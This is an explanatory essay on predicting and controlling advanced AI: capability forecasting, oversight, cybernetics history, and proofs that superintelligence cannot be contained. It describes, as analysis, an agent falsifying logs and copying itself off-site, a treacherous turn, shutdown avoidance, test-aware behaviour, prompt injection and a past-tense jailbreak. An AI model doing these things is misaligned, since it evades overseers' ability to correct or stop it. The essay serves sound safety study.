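# Can Advanced AI Be Predicted and Controlled? Surprising Capabilities, Human Intent and Human Oversight

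## What it means to predict an AI system and to control it

Engineers ordinarily expect a machine's makers to know beforehand what it will be able to do, and its operators to be able to direct it and switch it off. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) puts both expectations in doubt. Developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after they have released it. Researchers also disagree about whether people will still be able to direct and stop AI systems as those systems become more capable. The two problems are connected, since a supervisor who does not know what a system can do does not know what to guard against. But "predict" and "control" each have several meanings, and a conclusion about one meaning may not apply to the others.

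### How a model comes by its abilities

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Developers set the weights in stages through training, not by hand, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes. They first collect and clean a very large body of data, then run the network over billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and after each error an algorithm shifts the weights slightly towards the right answer. This stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

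Developers then train the model further to prepare it for use. They show it chosen examples and adjust its weights to favour answers that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a program can verify. Finally, they connect the model to other software, such as a memory, a web browser or a terminal. A model that uses such tools to take many steps towards a goal is an agent. Test scores can rise even after training ends if the developer gives the model more computing time to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

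CFG's *Unexpected capabilities*, an explainer for policymakers, describes AI models as "grown, not built". Their abilities come from training, and no one lists them in advance and builds them in. Pretraining optimises a model to predict text, which only partly matches the developer's aim of an accurate and helpful product. Engineers also cannot identify the abilities by inspecting the finished network, because the information is spread across billions or trillions of weights and present methods of tracing an output to its causes are unreliable. They must therefore rely on testing, which gives stronger evidence that a model can do something than that it cannot. In CFG's example of a hundred tests for lying, one lie shows that the model can lie, but a hundred honest answers show only that it did not lie in those cases. Even if the tests were a random sample of everything users will ask, which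 they never are, a hundred honest answers would be compatible (at the usual 95 per cent level) with a model that lies about 3 per cent of the time.

A test's result also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out a system's capabilities. This work is called elicitation. For safety purposes, a capability is anything a system can do when someone prompts, tunes and equips it well, even if it normally doesn't do it. For example, language models did poorly at adding large numbers, but their scores jumped when people prompted them to work step by step. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) therefore warned that a system that lacks an ability in one test may show it in a slightly different setting or after more training, and that any decision based on the ability being absent needs a wide safety margin.

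### Five targets of prediction

The quantity that developers predict best is the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. If a text has N pieces and the model gives the piece that actually comes next a probability pᵢ, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

so that lower is better and a perfect predictor would score zero. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating loss to a model's size, data and computing power, have held while models grew by six orders of magnitude. They are regularities that researchers have observed, with no proof that they must continue.

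Pretraining loss does not fully determine a model's average score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, because scores also depend on later training and on computing time when the model is used. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 improved about as much as scaling laws implied. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that its successor, GPT-5, probably took less computing power to train but still beat it on a range of benchmarks. A forecaster who looked only at training compute would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

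Averages hide how well a model does at particular skills. Suppose that one piece of text in a million depends on some skill, and that the error on those pieces falls from 5 to 0 between one model and another. The skill has gone from hopeless to perfect, but the overall loss has fallen by only 0.000005, too little to notice on a chart. Benchmark averages have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because models are better at some subjects than others. In one study cited in the 2026 report, models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. Researchers call an ability emergent when it is absent in weaker models, present in stronger ones, and was not predicted by extrapolating from the weaker ones. They still dispute how often this happens and whether better measurement would remove the surprise.

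Even if we knew exactly how much computing power an ability requires, we would not know when AI systems will have it. That depends on investment, chips, energy and how quickly better algorithms make computing power go further. Studies estimate the gain from algorithms at about threefold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. Over five years, a twofold annual gain compounds to 32-fold and a sixfold gain to 7,776-fold. This one input to the forecast is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than 200, and future investment is uncertain too.

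The hardest thing to predict is what a system will do in a particular situation. Its capabilities limit what it can do but don't determine what it will do. In an experiment described in the 2026 report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent could still find its way through the level, but "go to the coin" and "go to that spot" had been indistinguishable in training. Language models can also behave differently while scoring about the same on capability tests. Models that researchers had tuned to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, though their benchmark scores barely differed. Some recent models can also distinguish tests from real use, which makes their behavior in tests weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

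We can sometimes predict this target even when we cannot predict the other four. For example, an agent without permission to make payments will not make any through the company's bank account unless it finds a way around the restriction, and we can predict this without knowing its loss or benchmark scores. The prediction relies on controlling what the agent can do.

### The parts and degrees of control

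Control over an AI system is the ability of responsible people to set what the system does, notice when it departs from that, and correct or stop it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording only implies the need to notice departures, which people must do before they can correct them.

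*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) borrows from cybernetics the idea of a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and adds that whoever runs the loop needs enough speed, reach and force to deal with obstacles. An overseer who has the authority to stop an agent but reads its log only once each evening has little control over it if it sends a thousand messages an hour. The paper also defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people might keep control of an AI system and still lose control of something they care about more, such as their food supply.

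Setting a system's goal is more complicated than giving it an order. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of control described by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system carries out orders to the letter. Under implicit control, it interprets them with common sense, and under intention-based control, it works from a model of what the person wants. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders but does what it calculates people would approve of. Literal obedience is dangerous because orders are always incomplete, but each step away from it gives the system more latitude and makes its behavior harder for the person who gave the order to predict.

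Yampolskiy concludes from this that a system with some autonomy can never be under full control, because people cannot reliably control what they cannot predict. That does not follow if control is a loop. Uuk and colleagues point out that alignment, meaning that a system pursues the objectives its developers intend, is sufficient for control but not necessary, since safeguards might hold a misaligned system in check. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for that case by treating the AI as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. Developers need not predict each action to carry out such a plan, but they do need a fair idea of the system's capabilities, because a barrier that stops a mediocre hacker may not stop an excellent one. Forecasts of particular abilities therefore matter more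 to control than forecasts of a model's loss.

Control also comes in degrees. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort losses of control by severity and by how hard the damage is to halt. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain with great difficulty; "strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. They do not claim that the boundaries are exact. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for the far end of this range, where a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) traces a disagreement in the literature about how quickly control would be lost. Earlier authors mostly pictured a single threshold event, while some later ones describe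 a slow erosion of human influence.

A report that someone has "lost control" of an AI may describe a nuisance or a catastrophe, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control to a power-seeking AI "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, and none scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real deployment.

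### The director, the overseer and the system between them

A combined human-AI system consists of a model, its tools, and the people who direct and oversee it. The director gives the system its goal. The overseer checks the work and can correct or stop it, in person or through monitoring software. One person may hold both roles, and in a company several people usually share them with the model's developer.

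Two questions then sort the outcomes: whether the director means well, and whether the system does what the director wants.

| | The system follows the director | The system does not follow the director |
|---|---|---|
| **The director's intent is benign** | Intended use | Departure: a mistake, misalignment or hijacking. It becomes loss of control if no one can correct or stop the system |
| **The director's intent is harmful** | Misuse | Failed misuse: the system refuses, is unable, or does some other thing, harmless or not |

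In a hypothetical example, a firm lets an AI agent read, send and delete company email. A clerk in the accounts department directs the agent. An IT manager oversees it and can see its log and revoke its access.

On Monday the clerk asks the agent to remind customers of overdue invoices. The agent finds the twelve who are late and writes to them politely, which is intended use.

On Tuesday she asks the agent to clear her inbox, and it deletes two hundred unread messages. Her instruction was a poor proxy for what she wanted. The IT manager notices, restores the messages and narrows the agent's permissions, regaining control after an hour. It would be loss of control if the agent had instead falsified its log and copied itself to an outside server where nobody, inside or outside the firm, could stop it.

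On Wednesday a dishonest colleague takes over the clerk's desk. He has the agent study the managing director's style and write to the payroll office in her name, asking it to send next month's salaries to a new account. The agent does this very well. It is working properly, but the person setting its goal should not be the one setting it. On Thursday he tries again and the agent refuses, because its developer trained it to decline fraud. The misuse would also have failed if the agent had tried to comply and sent the payroll file to every customer by mistake, but the firm would have been no better off.

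In misuse, the wrong person controls the system, while in loss of control, no one does. Suppose a stranger sends the firm a message with hidden instructions to forward its bank details, and the agent complies. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. Whether it counts as a departure from instructions or as successful misuse depends on whether one treats the clerk or the stranger as the agent's director. Chin and colleagues note more generally that control is always relative to who has it and at what level.

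Shah and colleagues instead measure conduct against the developer's intent. They define misuse as a user instructing the system to do harm that the developer does not want, misalignment as the system knowingly acting against the developer's intent, and a mistake as harm that the system causes unknowingly. That suits a developer deciding which safeguards to build, but measuring against the director's intent makes one conflict easier to see. Whatever makes a system follow its director more faithfully moves cases from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so the system sorts the clerk's inbox properly but also carries out her colleague's fraud. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse in this way, although they think techniques that do not are possible in principle.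 Training a model to refuse harmful requests is only a partial remedy, since researchers have got past such training merely by putting the request in the past tense. Oversight helps in both rows, since an IT manager who reads the log can catch both the deleted messages and the payroll letter, provided that he did not order the letter himself.

Some harms fit none of the four cells. Shah and colleagues put "structural risks" in a separate category because they arise among many people, organisations and AI systems without any one of them being at fault. What Uuk and colleagues call passive loss of control can also result from intended use alone. For example, the agent at the firm does each task as asked, and the staff come to trust it and hand it more decisions. Eventually the decisions become too numerous and complex for the IT manager to check, so he no longer knows when to revoke the agent's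 access, though he still can.

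## Early arguments about machines that surprise their makers, 1950 to 2019

### Lovelace's claim and Turing's answer

The belief that a machine cannot surprise its maker is older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage began to design the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never completed. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the engine, along with her own commentary, *Notes by the Translator*, in which she warned readers not to exaggerate its powers. She wrote in Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reproduces, that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

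In a paper on whether machines can think, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called Ada Lovelace's remark reasonable on the evidence she had, but rejected the broader claim people later drew from it, that machines can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. A critic might answer that this reflects on Turing and not on the machine. Turing responded that the critic wrongly assumes that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether White can always force a win, yet nobody knows whether White can.

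Turing also described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-digit number, the program returned another within two seconds, and Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for an untried number. There are about ten million billion such numbers, so an observer who collected one output every two seconds for a thousand years would have seen the results for fewer than two in every million. Anyone with a copy of the program could predict its outputs by running it, so the challenge was only for people who could not see the program. But running a copy is useful for predicting a machine only if the copy can finish before the machine does, and can run where its actions do no harm.

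Machines that learn make the difficulty worse. Turing proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, partly with rewards that made it more likely to repeat what it had just done and punishments that made it less likely. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine but still able, to some extent, to predict its behavior, as schoolteachers can with their pupils. He also saw that each reward or punishment could answer at most one yes-or-no question about what the teacher wanted, so he wanted a language for giving the machine orders as well.

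### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture published in *Science* in May 1960, Wiener (1960) attacked the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. He accepted that we may in principle come to understand any machine we build, but argued that understanding takes time. If a machine acts faster than its owner can follow, the owner's criticism may come far too late to be useful. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its owner.

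Wiener added that the power to stop a machine is useless unless people know that it needs stopping. He compared an owner who doesn't know this to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. In another example, a bottle factory runs as programmed, for maximum productivity. The owner is able to switch it off, but unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. When people cannot interfere in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

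He thought war would make this especially hard. A machine built to decide when to launch missiles could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

Wiener's evidence that machines could already outdo their makers came from checkers. A simple game-playing program scores each possible position by adding up several features, such as the pieces gained or lost and their freedom to move:

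score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here each f is a feature and each w is the weight the program gives it. In the simplest programs, the programmer fixes the weights. A learning program reviews past games, calculates which weights would have best separated won positions from lost ones, and uses those weights in later games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours, such programs were markedly better at checkers than the people who had written them. He concluded that the programs had escaped from the "completely effective control" of their makers.

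Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best known of these programs, disagreed and published a refutation in *Science* that September. In its central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from those by rules the programmer laid down. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion too.

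Samuel was right about where the program's behavior came from. It had no wants, and every weight it used came from a procedure he had written. He was also right that Wiener's language of slaves and genies suggested a hostile will, for which there was no evidence. But Wiener's argument does not depend on a hostile will, since the bottle factory ruins its owner by carrying out his own instruction. The two men were closer on this point than their tone suggests, because both traced the danger to what people put into the machine.

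In his reply, Samuel overlooked the difference between writing a rule and knowing its results. He had put in a method for finding weights, but not the weights themselves, and if he had known good ones beforehand he would not have needed the method. Turing had identified this mistake ten years earlier. But Wiener claimed too much for his example. The program showed that a maker may be unable to foresee a machine's play, not that the maker may be unable to stop it. Samuel could switch the program off whenever he liked, and it could affect only a checkers board. It was also weaker than people came to believe. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes how one win in a publicised 1962 match against Robert Nealey grew with retelling into the false impression that computers had solved checkers.

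Samuel kept to his view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified", though he granted that computers had gone well beyond what Wiener expected of them in the early 1950s. He still thought people who followed Wiener were blaming the computer for human failings. Twenty years without disaster is fair evidence about the machines of those years, but few of them ran anything important faster than their owners could follow, which was the condition Wiener had attached to his warning.

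### How many responses a supervisor needs

Neither Wiener nor Samuel said how much a controller must be able to do in order to control something. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early cyberneticist, had given an exact answer for one kind of case in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined a regulator that meets a disturbance, chooses a response, and so produces an outcome. "Variety" was his word for the number of distinct possibilities, whether of disturbances, responses or outcomes. His law of requisite variety holds that, if no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, then

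number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

With 12 kinds of disturbance and 4 possible responses, at least 3 different outcomes will occur, however the regulator chooses. The regulator must use at least one response for 3 or more of the disturbances, and by the condition those disturbances lead to different outcomes.

A clock with only an hour hand makes a worked case. The hand should point to 12, but a disturbance may leave it at any of the twelve hours. The regulator can see where it is and may turn it forward by 0, 3, 6 or 9 hours. The best policy is this:

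| Where the disturbance leaves the hand | How far the regulator turns it | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 1 or 2 | 0 hours | 12, 1 or 2 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 9 hours | 12, 1 or 2 |
| 6, 7 or 8 | 6 hours | 12, 1 or 2 |
| 9, 10 or 11 | 3 hours | 12, 1 or 2 |

With four possible turns, no policy can reduce the hand's possible final positions to fewer than three. To bring the hand back to 12 every time, the regulator needs twelve different turns. In Ashby's phrase, only variety can destroy variety. A regulator that could not see the clock, or whose four turns were badly chosen, would leave more than three final positions.

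The law does not imply that people cannot supervise a system more capable than themselves, even if it can do more kinds of things than they can answer. The law concerns the number of responses, not intelligence, and its condition often does not hold. For example, the IT manager from the hypothetical firm earlier can revoke an email agent's access. The agent then does nothing, whether it was about to delete messages or to write to the payroll office. A single switch can in principle check a system with a thousand kinds of action, because it produces the same outcome for all of them. Even when several outcomes remain possible, the differences between them may not matter. 12, 1 and 2 may all be good enough if the owner of the clock only needs to know whether it is roughly noon.

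Ashby's law starts to limit the supervisor when he wants useful work as well as safety. An invoice with the wrong amount needs a different correction from one sent to the wrong customer, so a manager who can only approve or block will get either errors or no invoices. He can add to his responses with software that checks invoices, or reduce the disturbances by narrowing what the agent may do. Both are ordinary practice. Revoking the agent's access protects him only as long as it works for every disturbance. If the agent can copy itself to a server outside the firm, revoking its access is no longer guaranteed to stop it. He must also notice in time that he should revoke it, which was Wiener's point about ataxia. Greater capability therefore threatens supervision mainly by adding actions that the supervisor's existing responses can't control. How many it adds depends on the particular system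 and can't be worked out from Ashby's theorems.

### Machines that design better machines

Ashby's table stays the same size while the regulator works, but the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a way it might grow quickly. Good had long believed that machines would eventually match every human intellectual activity, as he wrote in a 1977 passage quoted in *A Eulogy for Jack Good* (2009). "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine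 would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought that the explosion would unquestionably follow, but his premises show only that each machine could design a better successor, not that the improvements would add up to much. Suppose that the first redesign gains 10 units of ability and that each later gain is half the one before. The gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each gain is instead a tenth larger than the last, the total grows without limit. Whether an explosion follows therefore depends on whether that ratio is above or below one, and on how long each redesign takes. Turing had made a similar comparison in 1950, between a mind and an atomic pile. A neutron entering the pile from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical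 size and grows if it is above it. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical and did not claim to know. Good's timing was wrong, since he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

In "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a 1993 NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said he expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He would be surprised, he wrote, if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because he thought our existing models of the future would stop working at that point. He also doubted that people could keep such a machine confined. He compared it to a person locked in a house who can talk only to jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner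 could spend a year planning a remark while about 32 seconds passed for the jailers, and over several years could surely come up with helpful advice that would also lead to the prisoner's release.

Vinge's story adds an opponent to Wiener's mismatch of time scales. It depends on two large assumptions, that the prisoner wants to leave and that the jailers act on advice they cannot check. If either is false, the prisoner does not escape. Later authors instead tried to prove mathematically that no one could contain such a machine.

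### Predicting the result without the moves

Vinge's singularity suggests that a mind greater than ours is unpredictable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, narrowed this claim in essays of 2008 such as "Belief in Intelligence". Suppose that an amateur plays Garry Kasparov, who had then recently retired as the strongest chess player in the world. A spectator cannot reliably predict Kasparov's moves, because if she could do so in any position, she could play at least as well as he does. Yet she can predict with great confidence that he will win, even though she knows almost nothing about how he will do it.

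Her confidence rests on two beliefs, that Kasparov is much the stronger player and that he is trying to win. If someone has paid him to lose, his skill makes a loss just as certain. Say that he is strong enough to get the result he wants in 99 games out of 100, and that the spectator thinks there is one chance in ten that he wants to lose. Her probability that he wins is

(0.9 × 0.99) + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.892

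If he becomes strong enough to get his way every time, the figure rises only to 0.9. Beyond a certain point, learning more about his strength hardly helps her, because her remaining uncertainty is about his aim. We rarely notice this with a chess player, because we know the aim from the rules and the prize money. We have no such guarantee about the aim of a trained AI system. Throughout its training, the agent that learned to collect a coin in one fixed place behaved exactly as an agent that wanted the coin would.

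Even someone who knows a system's goal may be able to predict only the quantity it is trying to raise. The owner of Wiener's factory could have predicted that it would make a great many bottles, but he did not foresee the bankruptcy that followed because the program took no account of sales.

The rule that one must know the goal has a partial exception. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help with most goals. If he is right, a forecaster who doesn't know a capable system's goal can still predict some worrying behavior. But the argument applies only to systems that plan over long periods and pursue distant results. A chess program that searches only for good moves does not try to protect its power supply,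 because doing so would not improve its position on the board.

### Limiting what a system can do and shaping what it wants

In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, sorted proposals for controlling a machine far more intelligent than people into two groups. The first, capability control, limits what the system can do. Its developers might confine it and restrict its contact with the outside world, give it too little computing power or data to become dangerous, or make cooperation serve its interests. They might also install tripwires, automatic checks that shut the system down when they detect signs of danger. In Ashby's terms, most of these measures either remove rows from the table or keep a working switch in it.

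Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. The obvious method is to write down rules or a goal, but this faces Wiener's problem of stating a purpose completely. Developers might also give the system modest goals, such as answering questions while otherwise having little effect on the world. They might have it work out what people would want if they thought longer and knew more, instead of giving it a finished list of values. Or they might start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, and enhance its intelligence.

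Bostrom thought capability control would help temporarily at best, because he doubted that people could hold a superintelligence back indefinitely, and because a system confined tightly enough to be safe may also be of little use. But motivation selection is harder to check. A system with the wrong aims, if it understood its position, would have good reason to behave well while it was weak and under observation, and to act on those aims once nobody could stop it. If this "treacherous turn", as Bostrom called it, can happen, observers cannot infer a system's aims from a long record of good conduct. How likely it is depends on whether AI systems develop lasting aims of their own and enough understanding to hide them. In 2014 Bostrom had arguments that they would, but no experimental evidence.

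K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned the assumption that advanced AI would be a single machine with aims. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that it could instead be a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources and then stops. One service might translate documents, another propose designs for a bridge and a third look for faults in the designs, while engineers choose among the results. Each could be far better than any person at its task without planning anything beyond it. Drexler applied the same idea to Good's intelligence explosion. AI research is itself a set of tasks, such as proposing network designs, running tests and comparing results, which developers can automate one at a time. Progress could then speed up greatly without a machine that rewrites itself, so people would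 not have to rely on such a machine being docile.

Bounded services would also be easier to predict, because the customer states the goal and can inspect the product before using it. But customers may not want the bounds. Gwern Branwen, an independent American writer, had argued in 2016 that systems that act on their own will tend to outperform systems that only advise, because they don't wait for a person at each step and can choose which information to gather next. A company that links many bounded services under a standing instruction to increase its profits has also built something much like an agent. Drexler accepted that people could build agents, but argued that they didn't have to in order to get the benefits of advanced AI. He expected that a world that already had many services would be better able to manage the agents that appeared. His proposal does less to address misuse, since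 criminals can order services too.

The general-purpose models of the 2020s do not exactly fit either Bostrom's picture or Drexler's, because the same network can translate a document and then stop, or pursue a goal through hundreds of steps. Whether it is a bounded service or an agent depends largely on what its user connects it to and asks it to do.

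## Proofs that advanced AI cannot be contained, and replies to them, 2016 to 2026

Vinge gave reasons to think that people could not confine a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Manuel Alfonseca, a computer scientist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, offered a mathematical proof with Cebrian and four other co-authors in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They argued that perfect containment would require solving the halting problem, which Turing had proved unsolvable in 1936.

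### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one whose only instruction is to go back to the start. For other programs, it is much harder to tell whether they finish. One example is a program that tries the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, and mathematicians have still not proved or disproved this. Anyone who could tell whether the program ever stops would settle the conjecture.

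Solving the halting problem would require a single procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly determines, in finite time, whether the program will stop on that input. Suppose someone claims to have such a procedure, called H. We can then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H returns "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if H returns "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, whichever answer H returns about it is wrong. The same argument works against every candidate for H, so no procedure is right about all programs.

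If we run the program and it stops, we have our answer, but if it is still running after a year, we don't know whether it will ever stop.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. The strategy needs a test, Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if it would not. For the sake of argument, the journal version grants that people can write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. The proof that the test cannot exist then has four steps:

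1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, once T has finished, carries out some harmful act.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful act.
4. Applying the test to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since T and I could be anything, the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

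This proves that no test for harm is right about every program. To apply the result to superintelligence, the paper assumes that such a machine is general enough to run any program on any input, and that at least one of the things it can do is harmful. Predicting what the machine will do would then include predicting what every program will do. The four steps are sound, so critics have mostly attacked this assumption and the definition of containment.

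The Max Planck Society announced the result in stronger terms than the paper used, under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), was more cautious than the preprint. It added that researchers had made progress on other unsolvable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and that a checker for harm would at best have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Alfonseca also thought that no one could fully control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of fields. According to Yuan (2021), he compared it to controlling a human being in all circumstances. No one can control a person that completely, but employers and courts still have a useful degree of control over people.

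### Rice's theorem

The same argument applies to properties other than harm. In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the full proof, which resembles the one about harm. One example uses the property of doubling every input number. For any program T and input I, one can build a program M that takes a number y, runs T on I, and returns 2y once T has finished. M has the property if T stops, but lacks it if T runs forever, because M then never returns anything. Anyone who could always tell whether a program doubles its input could therefore tell whether T stops. The same construction works for any other non-trivial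 property that a program lacks if it never returns anything. If such a program has the property, one applies the argument to the opposite property.

Alfonseca and colleagues give other examples of properties that no procedure can check for all programs, such as whether a program accepts exactly one password. They add that people might not know when a superintelligent machine had arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is also such a property. This last inference is weak, because people could tell that a particular chess program had beaten the world champion without a procedure that works on all programs.

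Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, not its text. A simple procedure can check whether a program contains any instruction that opens a network connection. If it contains none, and cannot create or call one, it will not use the network, whatever else it computes. Engineers can therefore sometimes guarantee a property of a program's behavior by restricting how it is written.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) used Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They similarly concluded that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture, because developers cannot count on checking for it afterwards. They also wanted a guarantee that the system always stops after a finite number of steps.

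### What a checker can still do

A month after the journal version, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The paper accepts the theorem but points out that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Researchers in formal verification, who prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, have verified an operating system.

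An example in Alfonseca and colleagues' own paper supports this reply. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among those of a given size for a very simple abstract computer. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. The best five-state program known in 2021 wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others of that size were still unresolved. Alfonseca and colleagues used this to show how hard even tiny programs are to analyse. But in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that the best known program was the five-state busy beaver. As Alfonseca and colleagues note, the theorem does not rule out an answer for any given size. It implies only that the methods needed must grow more complex without limit as the programs grow.

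A checker may also block any program it cannot verify as harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a strategy that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. The theorem shows that no checker can do both, but one can still block every harmful program if it also blocks some harmless ones. Such a checker would block HaltHarm unless someone supplied a proof that T never stops. Alfonseca and colleagues regard a positive error rate as unavoidable, but all of the errors can be false alarms. A checker becomes less useful as it blocks more harmless programs, and one that blocks everything is safe but worthless. The theorem does not determine how many useful programs a cautious checker must block in practice.

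CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but actually carries out only those that serve some purpose. Developers could build an AI system that never runs arbitrary programs. A present-day language model working alone comes close to this, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text and always stops if its answer has a length limit. An agent with a terminal, however, can write new programs and run them within seconds. CSER is right that engineers could build a more limited system, but the agents that people find most useful can often run arbitrary programs.

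An operator can meet Melo and colleagues' demand that the system always stop by putting a time limit on the programs an agent runs. The halting problem then no longer applies, because anyone can run a copy until the limit and see what it does. But running a copy predicts harm only if the copy's surroundings behave like the real world. A time limit also doesn't make a program safe, since the program could delete a company's records and stop within a second.

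Limited memory also removes the impossibility in principle. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs without outside input for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But checking every state is impractical, because one kilobyte of memory already allows about 10^2466 states, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Checking every input is also impractical, because a model that distinguishes 50,000 pieces of text has about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 pieces.

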